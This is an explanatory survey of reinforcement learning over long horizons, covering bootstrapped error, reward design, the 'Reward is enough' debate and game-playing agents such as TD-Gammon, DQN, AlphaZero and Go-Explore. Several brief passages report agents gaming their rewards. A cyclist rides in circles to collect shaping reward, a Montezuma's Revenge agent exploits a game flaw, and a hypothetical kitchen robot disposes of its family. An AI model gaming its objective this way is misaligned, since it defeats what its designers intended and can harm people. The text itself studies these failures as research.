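Even a learner that has seen the reward many times can fail to pass its value back accurately, because each bootstrapped estimate includes the error of the next one. Suppose there is no discounting and a neural network's estimate for every state ends up 0.01 higher than its target. The estimate for the last state before the reward is then 0.01 too high, the one before it 0.02, and the one for the first state of a 512-step task 5.12. Yet each estimate is only 0.01 above its own target, so the accumulated error can't be detected from the TD errors. With 64-step returns, only eight estimates separate the first state from the reward, and the same bias adds up to 0.08.

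Errors that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low partly cancel out, so the total error grows more slowly. Q-learning's overestimation, however, tends to push errors in the same direction, which reduces this cancelling. Discounting also limits the total. With γ = 0.99, a constant error of 0.01 per step can never add up to more than 1, though discounting shrinks distant rewards as well.

Sometimes the errors grow without limit. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives an example with two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, where w is a single adjustable weight. The first state leads to the second, and there is no reward, so both values should be zero. If w starts at 1, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, an update to the first state moves its value from 1 towards 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. This raises w, which also raises the second state's value, so the next target is higher still. If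 the learner updates only the first state, w grows by almost 10 per cent each time and passes 100 after 50 updates.

This problem comes from combining bootstrapping, function approximation (values that share weights) and off-policy learning (training on data that doesn't match the agent's own behaviour), which Sutton and Barto call the *deadly triad*. Removing any one of the three fixes the problem in this example. With a separate entry for each state, nothing would push the second value up. With Monte Carlo returns, the target would be the true return of zero. If the agent learned from its own behaviour, it would visit the second state as often as the first, and each time the episode ended there without a reward, the update would cut w by 40 per cent. The combination doesn't always cause trouble, but it is hard to avoid when a neural network has to learn from recorded data.

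A different kind of error arises when two states look the same to the learner, as in the apple room with and without the key. In a 1980 experiment by Cronin, pigeons could peck a red or a green light. Pecking red produced a yellow light, then a blue light, then food. Pecking green produced blue, then yellow, then nothing. The pigeons ended up pecking green about 90 per cent of the time. Enquist and colleagues reproduced the experiment with their chaining model.

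The chaining model explains this if the birds could not tell the early blue light from the late one. Blue sometimes came just before food, so it gained value, and pecking green was the quickest way to see it. When Cronin instead showed only one colour after each peck, yellow after red and blue after green, another group of pigeons pecked red about 95 per cent of the time.

Memory can separate states that look alike, but it also increases the number of situations a learner has to learn about. A learner that perceives ten different stimuli and responds only to the latest one has ten situations to learn about. If it treats every sequence of the last three stimuli as a separate situation, it has 1,000, and it meets each one less often. Unless it can generalise from one sequence to another, it may need much more experience.

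### Tests with up to a billion steps

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied how a long horizon affects learning when the agent doesn't have to explore. They used *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training. The four tasks were simulated robot problems: moving eight cubes into place, solving two versions of the Lights Out puzzle by pressing buttons with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid body through a giant maze. The agent had to learn to reach any goal from any starting point, and the only reward signal was whether it had reached the goal.

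For each task, Park and colleagues generated up to a billion recorded steps, 1,000 times as many as in a typical offline dataset. The recordings showed aimless activity, such as moving random cubes or pressing random buttons. To remove other difficulties, the researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and tested them only on goals similar to those in the data.

Park and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning methods with one that only imitates the recordings. None could solve all four tasks with a billion steps, and all four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes. On other tasks, success often levelled off far below 100 per cent as the data grew. They also trained one method with networks up to 35 times larger. The largest had 591 million weights and took eight days to train. Larger networks helped on some tasks but weren't enough to master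 them. Nine further sets of changes, to learning rates, network designs and other settings, made no substantial difference across all the tasks.

To find out why, Park and colleagues used a combination lock with two actions per state and between 256 and 4,096 states. An agent exploring the longest lock at random would need 2^4096 attempts to open it, but the agents learned from recordings that covered every part of the lock evenly, so exploration played no role. The experiment compared Q-learning with a deep network (DQN) using one-step targets with a version using 64-step targets. Both had the same correct values to learn, but in the longest lock, value has to pass through 4,096 bootstrapped estimates with one-step targets and only 64 with 64-step targets.

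The one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the end of the lock, as one would expect if small errors were accumulating. A bigger network or a lower learning rate gave little or no improvement. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some untried combination of settings might still work, so they claim only that one-step learning scales poorly.

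The robot tasks partly support this explanation. Switching one method from one-step to n-step targets, with the same network and training objective, substantially improved its results on many tasks, even with the most data. But the imitation method also failed on the eight-cube task, and accumulated TD error can't be the reason, because that method doesn't bootstrap. Progress on that task required splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing a nearby subgoal and the other choosing actions to reach it. Park and colleagues argue that the link between a distant goal and the right next action can be too complicated for one network to learn, even with perfect values. Only their method, which shortens the horizon for both values and policy, made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

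To check whether the recordings lacked something the agents needed, Park and colleagues confirmed that the same methods solved versions with fewer objects, using recordings made in the same way. This is not conclusive, because the number of possible arrangements rises steeply with each added cube. Stronger evidence that the recordings were not the problem is that methods with shorter horizons made progress with the same recordings.

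### The limits of looking less far ahead

Training on shorter stretches of behaviour, to avoid the errors that come with long horizons, can fail however much data there is. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes small problems where this happens. In one, the agent earns 1 point for each greedy choice, but even a single greedy choice leads to a large penalty at the end. With 11 choices and a penalty of 100, an agent that is always greedy earns 11 points before the penalty and −89 overall, while one that is never greedy earns 0. A learner that counts only the points before the penalty will make the greedy choice every time. In another problem, the first action decides the outcome, but all the training segments start after it and look identical.

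These examples are correct, but they apply only to learners that ignore everything outside the segment. The n-step methods that Park and colleagues tested add the estimated value of the state at the end of the segment. As long as that state records whether the agent has been greedy, the penalty can still reach earlier choices. Nidadala and Guthi present their work as complementing the earlier findings. Park and colleagues point out a different weakness in the n-step methods. These methods count the rewards that followed the recorded actions, whether or not those actions were good, so they assume that the recorded behaviour is close to the best possible within each short segment.

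Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that training on distant goals can also make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. A common way to train a goal-reaching agent is to take a state from later in a recording and treat it as if it had been the goal all along. Zhou and colleagues varied how far ahead these training goals lay. In the tests, a perfect planner gave every agent subgoals at the same short distance. Agents that learned by imitation were still much worse at reaching these subgoals if their training goals had been far away. The effect was smaller for reinforcement learning agents, and its size depended on the training objective.

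Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a distant goal provides little information about the next action. If a robot can move three objects in any order and end with the same arrangement, that arrangement doesn't show which object to move first. They prove that, under standard assumptions, this information never increases with distance. An agent trained mostly on distant goals can learn to give little weight to goals in general. Mixing in unrelated goals also harmed every method, which fits this account better than one based on distance alone. The main comparison averages results from four simulated manipulation tasks with three training runs each, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

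### The effective horizon

Worst-case bounds are too pessimistic to explain why ordinary algorithms with random exploration often succeed. Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a measure to distinguish easy problems from hard ones, and based it on a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). To choose its first action, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions several times, finishing each episode with random actions, and averages the total rewards for each sequence. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average, then chooses each later action the same way.

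With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T² × A^k × N steps, where N is the number of random completions per sequence. Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon* as

H = k + log_A N

where N is the smallest number that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy, and k is whichever depth makes H smallest. The total cost is then T²A^H, so H takes the place that the full length T has in the worst-case bound.

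Consider an agent that makes 20 choices among 10 options and learns its score only at the end. Suppose each correct choice earns 1 point. If the first choice is correct and the rest are random, the agent scores 2.9 points on average, compared with 1.9 if the first choice is wrong. A few dozen random completions per option will usually reveal this difference, so k = 1 is enough and H is between 2 and 3. GORP needs about 160,000 steps. Now suppose the agent gets a point only if all 20 choices are correct, much as in the chain task. Random completions almost never score, and H rises to about 20. The second version is harder because a partly correct sequence earns no more than a completely wrong one, not because of the delay, which is the same in both.

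To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic problems from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 based on levels from the Procgen suite, and 33 that were small grid worlds. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. They mapped every state of each problem, up to tens of millions of states, to calculate the best policy exactly. Then they trained two standard algorithms on each problem for 5 million steps. PPO, a policy gradient method with a critic, found the best policy in 95 problems, and DQN did so in 117.

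In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent could act perfectly just by choosing, at each step, the action that would lead to the most reward on average if it played randomly afterwards. PPO solved 80 of those 104 problems, but only 15 of the other 51. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions per step, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ training steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a much lower bound of roughly 180 million, and both PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

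The table compares three bounds as predictors. The correlations show how well each bound ranks the solved problems by the training they needed. The accuracy figures show how often each bound correctly predicts whether the algorithm will succeed within 5 million steps.

| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
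| R-MAX bound (S × A × T) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |
| Training needed by the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 | 85% | 99% |

The effective horizon predicts how problems rank for one algorithm about as well as the other algorithm's results do. Its advantage in predicting success is less clear for DQN. DQN solved three-quarters of the problems, so always predicting success would be right 75 per cent of the time, and two older measures were right 85 per cent of the time. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best cut-off for each predictor using the same problems, which inflates all the accuracy figures.

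They also tested whether the measure could predict the effect of adding intermediate rewards, using 77 modified versions of the grid worlds. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Most older measures can't predict any change because they don't depend on rewards, but one that does had a correlation of 0.70 for DQN.

Researchers can calculate the effective horizon for a new task only if they can map the whole task, and Laidlaw and colleagues defined it only for deterministic problems with a fixed set of actions. It doesn't account for generalisation, so a task can be easier than the measure predicts when a network can use what it has learned in one state in similar states. It also leaves out the errors that Park and colleagues found accumulating over long horizons, because GORP averages complete returns and never trains one estimate on another.

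## How far has reward alone carried artificial agents?

Four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, including Richard Sutton, made the best-known case for reward in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in some environment. These abilities include perception, language, social skill and imitation, which researchers have usually treated as separate problems.

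On this view, nobody needs to reward each ability separately, because maximising a simple reward can require complicated behaviour if the environment is complicated enough. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects. In the real world, it could earn more points by learning how tides move pebbles, persuading people to help it, or founding a company to collect pebbles.

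### A goal and a means

The hypothesis concerns reward as a goal, not how an agent becomes good at reaching that goal. Some of that ability could have come from natural selection. For instance, a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will develop sophisticated intelligence in practice if their environment is complex enough. They don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which it would fail.

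Both claims differ from the older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that a reward can express any goal. Several objections to *Reward is enough* apply to that hypothesis instead.

Despite the title of "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues don't expect reward to work without help. They allow agents to watch others and build models of the world. They also address the worry that reward carries too little information to learn from, partly by pointing to bootstrapping, in which a value function turns a rare reward into many secondary signals. But this helps only once the agent has found some reward. They write that learning from a very long stream of experience is impossible without feedback along the way.

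The best tests of the conjecture so far come from games, where researchers can give an agent little besides a score.

### Backgammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built the backgammon program TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. He wrote in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that board games appealed to him because they are very complex but have clear-cut inputs and performance measures. The program was a neural network that looked at a position and estimated how the game would end. At each turn it considered every legal move for its dice roll and chose the one with the best estimated outcome. It played both sides and learned from the results with TD(λ).

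The network started with random weights, so at first it played at random. It then trained on 300,000 games against itself, according to an entry in the online catalogue *Backgammon Books*. Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* (1994) reports that it reached a strong intermediate level with only a raw description of the board as input. This was better than a network trained on a large collection of expert moves could do. When Tesauro added hand-designed input features, the program reached a strong master level, close to the best human players. A later version, which also looked ahead to the opponent's replies, trained on 1.5 million games and lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point.

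Reward took the program from random play to a good club standard, and human knowledge and search helped it improve further. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* (1996), Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair asked how much even the initial progress owed to TD learning. They trained a similar network with a much cruder method that doesn't assign credit to individual moves. They made a slightly altered copy of the current network, let the two play a few games, and shifted the network's weights a little towards the copy's if the copy won most of them. After 100,000 rounds, their network won about 40 per cent of its games against a benchmark program that Tesauro had released.

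Pollack and Blair concluded that much of TD-Gammon's success came from self-play and from backgammon itself. The dice take players into varied positions without deliberate exploration. Even two terrible players will eventually finish a game, so a reward always arrives. Self-play also supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage. Go has no dice. When another team tried much the same method on a small 9 × 9 Go board, the network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat a weak program.

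The experiment shows that a network can become a fairly good player by training on wins, without passing the value of a win back from move to move. It doesn't show that TD learning was useless, because the network remained far weaker than TD-Gammon at its best.

### Atari

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, on 49 Atari games. DQN received screen images and the score, and it used the same network design and settings for every game. It trained on each game for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. In 29 of the 49 games, it scored at least 75 per cent as much as a professional games tester.

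In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN averaged about 400 points, against about 32 for the human tester. It learned to tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind the bricks and destroyed them from the back. In Montezuma's Revenge, DQN scored zero, while the tester scored over 4,000.

Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge differ mainly in how much an agent must do before the first reward. Random play in Breakout knocks out a brick or two per game, so Q-learning has a reward to pass back almost immediately. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come from a key on the far side of a room. The character has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to the key. The character loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull.

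DQN explored by pressing random buttons some of the time. If the route has six stages and random play gets through each one time in 20, it would complete the whole route once in 64 million tries. Until that happens, Q-learning has no reward to pass back. Even finding the key would have left a problem, because DQN's discounting shrank a reward seven seconds away to about a third of its value.

Later programs have surpassed these scores. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger set, including Montezuma's Revenge, using extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. In 2021, EfficientZero achieved a median score above that benchmark on 26 games, not including Montezuma's Revenge, after only two hours of play on each. EfficientZero learns a model of each game and plans with it. Both programs therefore did more than pass the game's score backward.

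### Go and chess

Silver and colleagues rely most on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its reward is 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned without any human games, and players have since studied the new openings and strategies it found. A closely related program, AlphaGo Zero, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. The older version had started by imitating human players.

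AlphaZero started with more than a reward. According to Herbert Roitblat in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, its designers also supplied the rules, a suitable way to represent the board and moves, itself as an opponent, and a method for searching the tree of possible moves. The rules matter a great deal because they let the program work out exactly where any sequence of moves would lead. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned its own model of the game for planning and played as well as AlphaZero, so designers don't have to write that model by hand. MuZero still used tree search and self-play.

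AlphaZero also had far more experience than any person could get. It played about 44 million games of chess in training, which would take someone playing ten games a day 12,000 years. DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips to complete the training in nine hours. The feasibility claim therefore holds for AlphaZero with DeepMind's computing resources but, on this evidence, fails for an agent limited to the amount of experience a person can get.

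### Objections to reward as a goal

Roitblat thinks the hypothesis is too vague to mean much. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

Silver and colleagues agree that a designer could produce any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. Their claim is stronger: many different simple rewards would produce similar abilities. This could be false, but it is hard to say what result would refute it. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles never learned to talk, a defender could blame a weak learning algorithm or an environment that was too simple. The conjecture about trial and error would be easier to test if its supporters specified an environment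 and how much experience an agent would need in it.

*Reward is enough* also gives the example of a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and so needs perception, memory and even the social skill to get children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot could also keep the kitchen clean by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, somebody has to add constraints, and choosing them takes intelligence that the reward did not supply. The objection shows that a robot can earn high reward by behaving badly, but not that it would lack intelligence, since getting rid of all these things might require a good deal of it.

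In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) object to reducing every goal to one number. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain, reproduction and social norms. Silver and colleagues suggest that a reward can be a weighted combination of such objectives, but weighted sums are known to miss some of the possible trade-offs between them.

Suppose a cleaning robot has three options. Scrubbing all day earns 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, doing nothing earns 0 and 10, and gentle cleaning earns 4 and 4. If cleanliness has weight w and quiet has weight 1 − w, the three totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so no weighting makes gentle cleaning the best choice, even if the owner would much prefer some of both.

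A single number can still solve this problem if it isn't a weighted sum. The robot could get 1 point at the end of the day if both totals reach 4, and nothing otherwise. But this reward comes late, and the robot has to keep track of both totals to learn from it. The choice of goal can therefore make it harder to pass reward backward.

Vamplew and colleagues prefer a *vector reward*, which keeps a separate number for each objective, so the agent can learn about all of them and change its priorities later. The basic mechanism stays the same, because TD learning can pass each number back in the same way. They also argue that even if a single reward did produce general intelligence, an agent that maximised it without restraint would be dangerous. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips no matter what harm it causes.

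### Goals that a reward cannot express

The mathematical limits are clearest for a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such a reward can convey any task a designer has in mind. Doina Precup and Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

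"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" (Abel et al., 2021) considers three ways a designer can specify a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking sequences of states and actions. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. It also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does.

One example has two states with two actions in each. The designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. If the other three policies must all be exactly optimal, both actions have to be equally good in each state, which makes the forbidden policy optimal too. The designer can avoid this by letting the accepted policies be only close to optimal and giving slightly less reward for the second action in each state.

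For other tasks, no choice of rewards can make every good route earn more than every bad one. Suppose an agent comes to two forks in a row and should turn the same way at both. Its state records which fork it has reached, but not how it turned before. Turning left earns a at the first fork and c at the second, while turning right earns b and d. The two good routes earn a + c and b + d, and the two bad ones earn a + d and b + c. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the good routes can't both earn more than both bad ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

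The problem disappears if the state includes the first turn, because the designer can then reward a matching turn at the second fork. Leaving the key out of the state caused a similar problem in Key-to-Door. A reward could depend on the agent's whole history, but Abel and colleagues point out that the number of possible histories grows so quickly that such rewards may be impractical to learn from.

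Their results show that Markovian rewards cannot express some tasks, but not how common such tasks are. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when these rewards can express tasks in three classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and *modal* tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does.

These limits apply more to the older reward hypothesis than to *Reward is enough*, which requires only that some rewards lead to intelligence and allows the environment to depend on history. Abel and colleagues also leave the learning process for future work, so their results don't show whether an agent can pass a reward back once a designer has found a suitable one.

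### Objections to trial and error

Roitblat's second argument, which does concern learning, is that reward can select among actions but cannot create them. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly like a bat, however useful flying would be. Designers supply the actions an artificial agent can choose from.

Reward can only select among the elementary actions an agent already has, but combining those actions can produce new behaviour. DQN had no single action for digging a tunnel in Breakout, but it learned to dig one through a sequence of moves. Reward can therefore select a sequence of actions that no designer had thought of. The harder problem is how much trial and error it takes to find one.

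Glukhov argues that some discoveries are not combinations of this kind. His example is sending data over a noisy line. Repeating the signal reduces errors but takes longer, and an agent could find the best number of repeats by trial and error. *Block codes* instead add a short summary to each block of data, which the receiver uses to repair mistakes. Glukhov calls block codes an invention, and says inventions are human creations that no reward-maximising agent could reproduce.

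Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaTensor gave a reason to doubt this. It used reinforcement learning to search for ways to multiply grids of numbers in fewer steps. For 4 × 4 grids in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a method with 47 multiplications, while the best method known until then, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49. AlphaTensor didn't learn from reward alone either, since it also trained on generated problems with known answers. But its result is hard to describe as only an adjustment of something people had already invented.

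Two of Glukhov's other points are stronger. A kitchen robot can't safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill, because somebody would have to die before there was a penalty to pass back. Some activities also offer too few trials. A person might start two or three companies in a lifetime, which is not enough to tell skill from luck. Both points challenge the conjecture about learning, and a better reward would not solve either problem.

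### Sutton's position in 2025

Four years later, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (David Silver and Sutton, 2025) still mentions the argument that one reward, pursued well enough, may produce broad intelligence. But it also acknowledges that reinforcement learning agents mastered many simulated problems with precisely defined rewards but did not carry that success over to open-ended problems in the real world.

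They propose that agents learn over months or years from signals such as exam results, heart rate or the strength of a new material. A second network would combine these signals into a reward according to what the user wants, and adjust the combination when the user is unhappy. This partly answers the objections about goals, though they acknowledge that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. To pass reward backward, they call for new ways to estimate values from streams of experience that have not ended, and for new methods of *temporal abstraction*, which lets an agent reason in larger units than single steps.

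Sutton was more combative in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that large language models are the wrong place to start because they imitate people and have no real goal. When Patel asked why developers couldn't start with human knowledge and add experience later, Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad".

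AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100–0, which supports the view that reward alone can produce complex behaviour. TD-Gammon does not support it, because it needed hand-made features to get from intermediate to master level. Silver and Sutton present AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for mathematical proofs, as an early success of learning from experience, but it does not support the view either, because it started with about 100,000 human proofs before generating 100 million of its own.

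Patel also asked how a reward that is years away, such as the payoff from a start-up, could guide learning. Sutton's answer was the value function. When a chess player captures a piece, the player's estimated chance of winning rises, and that rise immediately reinforces the capture. In the same way, progress on a start-up raises the founder's expectation of success, which reinforces the steps that produced that progress.

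The actor-critic method, applied to a human career, explains how a founder can learn during the ten years before the money arrives. It works only if the founder's estimates of progress are already roughly right. A chess player can learn from thousands of games which positions tend to win, but a first-time founder has no earlier start-ups to learn from and must learn what counts as progress from other sources, such as smaller projects or other people's experience.

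## What kinds of added structure make long behaviours learnable?

A learner on a long task can fail to find any reward, or it can find one and fail to work out which actions earned it. Most kinds of added structure help mainly with one of these problems. Intermediate rewards can help with both, because they are easier to find than the final reward and come sooner after the actions that earned them.

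### Intermediate rewards

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for signs of progress. The agent may learn to collect these rewards instead of doing the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the start, earning a reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to prevent this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

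F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the cyclist would lose as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it, so a full lap would earn nothing. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards, discounted as usual, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends only on the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward could make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward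 Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave a given task's best policies unchanged.

In the chain task with ten options and ten steps, suppose a state's potential is the number of correct steps so far, with no discounting. Each correct step before the last then earns 1 extra point, and an error after three correct steps loses 3 points. Completing the sequence loses the 9 points earned on the way, but so does an error at the last step, so the final reward still makes the correct option better. The learner finds out immediately whether each step was right. If it chooses at random in each state until it finds the right option, then sticks with it, it needs about 91 attempts on average. Without the extra rewards, it would need about 10 billion to reach the final reward once.

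That saving depends on the designer knowing which states are closer to the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner that starts with the potentials as its action values makes the same updates as one that starts from zero and receives the shaping rewards. Potential-based shaping is therefore a first guess at the value function, and it helps to the extent that the guess is good.

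Designers often use intermediate rewards without this guarantee. OpenAI did so for OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 actions per agent. The agents earned rewards for winning and for collecting gold, killing opponents and destroying buildings. In April 2019 they beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI had reported raising the discount factor during training from 0.998 to 0.9997. Even at 0.9997, a win 20,000 steps away is discounted to about a 400th of its value, so the agents must have learned much of their early play from rewards that came sooner.

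OpenAI had tested how much these rewards mattered with an earlier agent that played a simpler, one-against-one game. When the agent trained on wins and losses alone, it learned about ten times more slowly. It still reached the level of a semi-professional, but it was weaker than OpenAI's best agent trained with intermediate rewards.

### Starting near the goal and returning to promising places

Starting practice near the reward also makes the reward easier to find. In the ten-step chain, starting next to the reward and moving the start back one state at a time cuts the number of attempts to about 100. Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI applied this idea to Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. They recorded one person playing the game and saved the state of the game throughout. The agent first practised from a point near the end of the recording. Once it matched or beat the person's result from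 that point in a fifth of its attempts, the starting point moved a little earlier.

The agent eventually learned to play from the beginning and scored 74,500 points, in a game where DQN had scored zero. The recording supplied only starting points and scores to match. The agent learned how to play between those points from the game's own rewards, without copying the person's actions. It also exploited a flaw in the game to make a key reappear. The method worked less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. It also needs a simulator that can restart from any saved moment, which a robot in a real kitchen does not have.

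Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021, finds its own starting points. Ecoffet's team thought earlier methods failed for two reasons. An agent might discover a promising area, leave it and stop trying to return. Or it might try to return but fail because it kept making random moves on the way. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It treats two moments as the same place if their screen images match after being converted to grey and heavily shrunk. It picks a place from the archive, restores the game to that point, explores at random from there, and adds any new places it finds.

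In the earlier estimate for the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, random play had a one in 20 chance of getting through each of six stages. Saving progress after each stage cuts the number of tries from 64 million to about 120.

Go-Explore scored over 43,000 points, about four times the previous best, without any knowledge specific to the game. Its first phase produces only fixed lists of moves, which fail if anything unexpected happens. A second phase therefore trains a policy that can cope with disturbances, using Salimans and Chen's method with Go-Explore's best routes in place of the human recording. A later version learned to travel back to places in its archive, so it didn't need to restore saved games.

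### Two ways to find a diamond

Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and build things from them, has become a standard test for long behaviours. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, dig stone to make a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron to make an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep enough to find one. Random play almost never gets past the first few steps.

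OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) used demonstrations to get further. Many hours of Minecraft play are available online, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their keystrokes, and trained a network to work out the keystrokes from the video. It used this network to label 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a policy to imitate what the players did. It then improved the policy with reinforcement learning, rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

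The resulting agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of its ten-minute episodes. An agent that started from random behaviour, with the same rewards, received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. The intermediate rewards were not enough on their own, because even the first was too hard to find by pressing keys at random. Imitation made the agent likely to do the sorts of things that players do, so it found rewards often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

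DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), obtained diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings. Every run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. An actor-critic then trains on sequences that the world model generates. The agent needs less real experience because it can learn from many generated sequences for each real one.

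DreamerV3 earned 1 point the first time in each episode that it reached each of 12 milestones, from the log to the diamond, so it did not have to connect the first log with a diamond through a single reward. Someone who knew the route had chosen those milestones. The game was also easier than the one OpenAI used. DreamerV3 could make an item with a single action, while OpenAI's agent had to move a mouse pointer around the crafting menus. DreamerV3 could also break blocks faster than a normal player. Its results show that an agent can find diamonds without demonstrations, but not that a world model would have helped OpenAI's agent succeed when it started from random behaviour.

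Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned to get diamonds without practising in the game. It trained a world model on recordings of people playing, then practised entirely inside that model. This avoids trial and error in the real environment, but it brings back the need for human data.

### Skills as longer steps

*Hierarchical* reinforcement learning shortens a task by treating a stretch of behaviour as a single choice. The best-known version comes from a 1999 paper by Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, who called such a stretch an *option*. An option has a policy, a set of states in which it can start and a rule for when it stops. "Go to the door" could be an option that starts anywhere in the room and stops at the door. An agent with options that last ten steps each can complete a 100-step task with ten choices.

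Either a person must define the options or the agent must discover them. In *skill chaining*, which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009, the agent first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby. It identifies the states from which that option usually succeeds, then learns a second option that reaches one of those states, and a third that reaches a state where the second works. The agent therefore learns skills in order backward from the reward, much as the starting point moved backward in Salimans and Chen's experiment. It must still reach the goal once before it can learn the first option.

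Hierarchy could help in several ways, such as improving exploration or letting the agent reuse skills. In *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022) tried to isolate its effect on credit assignment. In their algorithm, the higher levels choose states for the lower levels to reach, and the algorithm treats whatever state the agent reaches as if the higher level had chosen it. If a high-level action can last up to ten steps, one update can then pass value from a state directly to any of the ten states before it, whatever the agent did in between. Value can therefore cross 100 steps in ten jumps, which de Vries and colleagues compare to skip connections over time.

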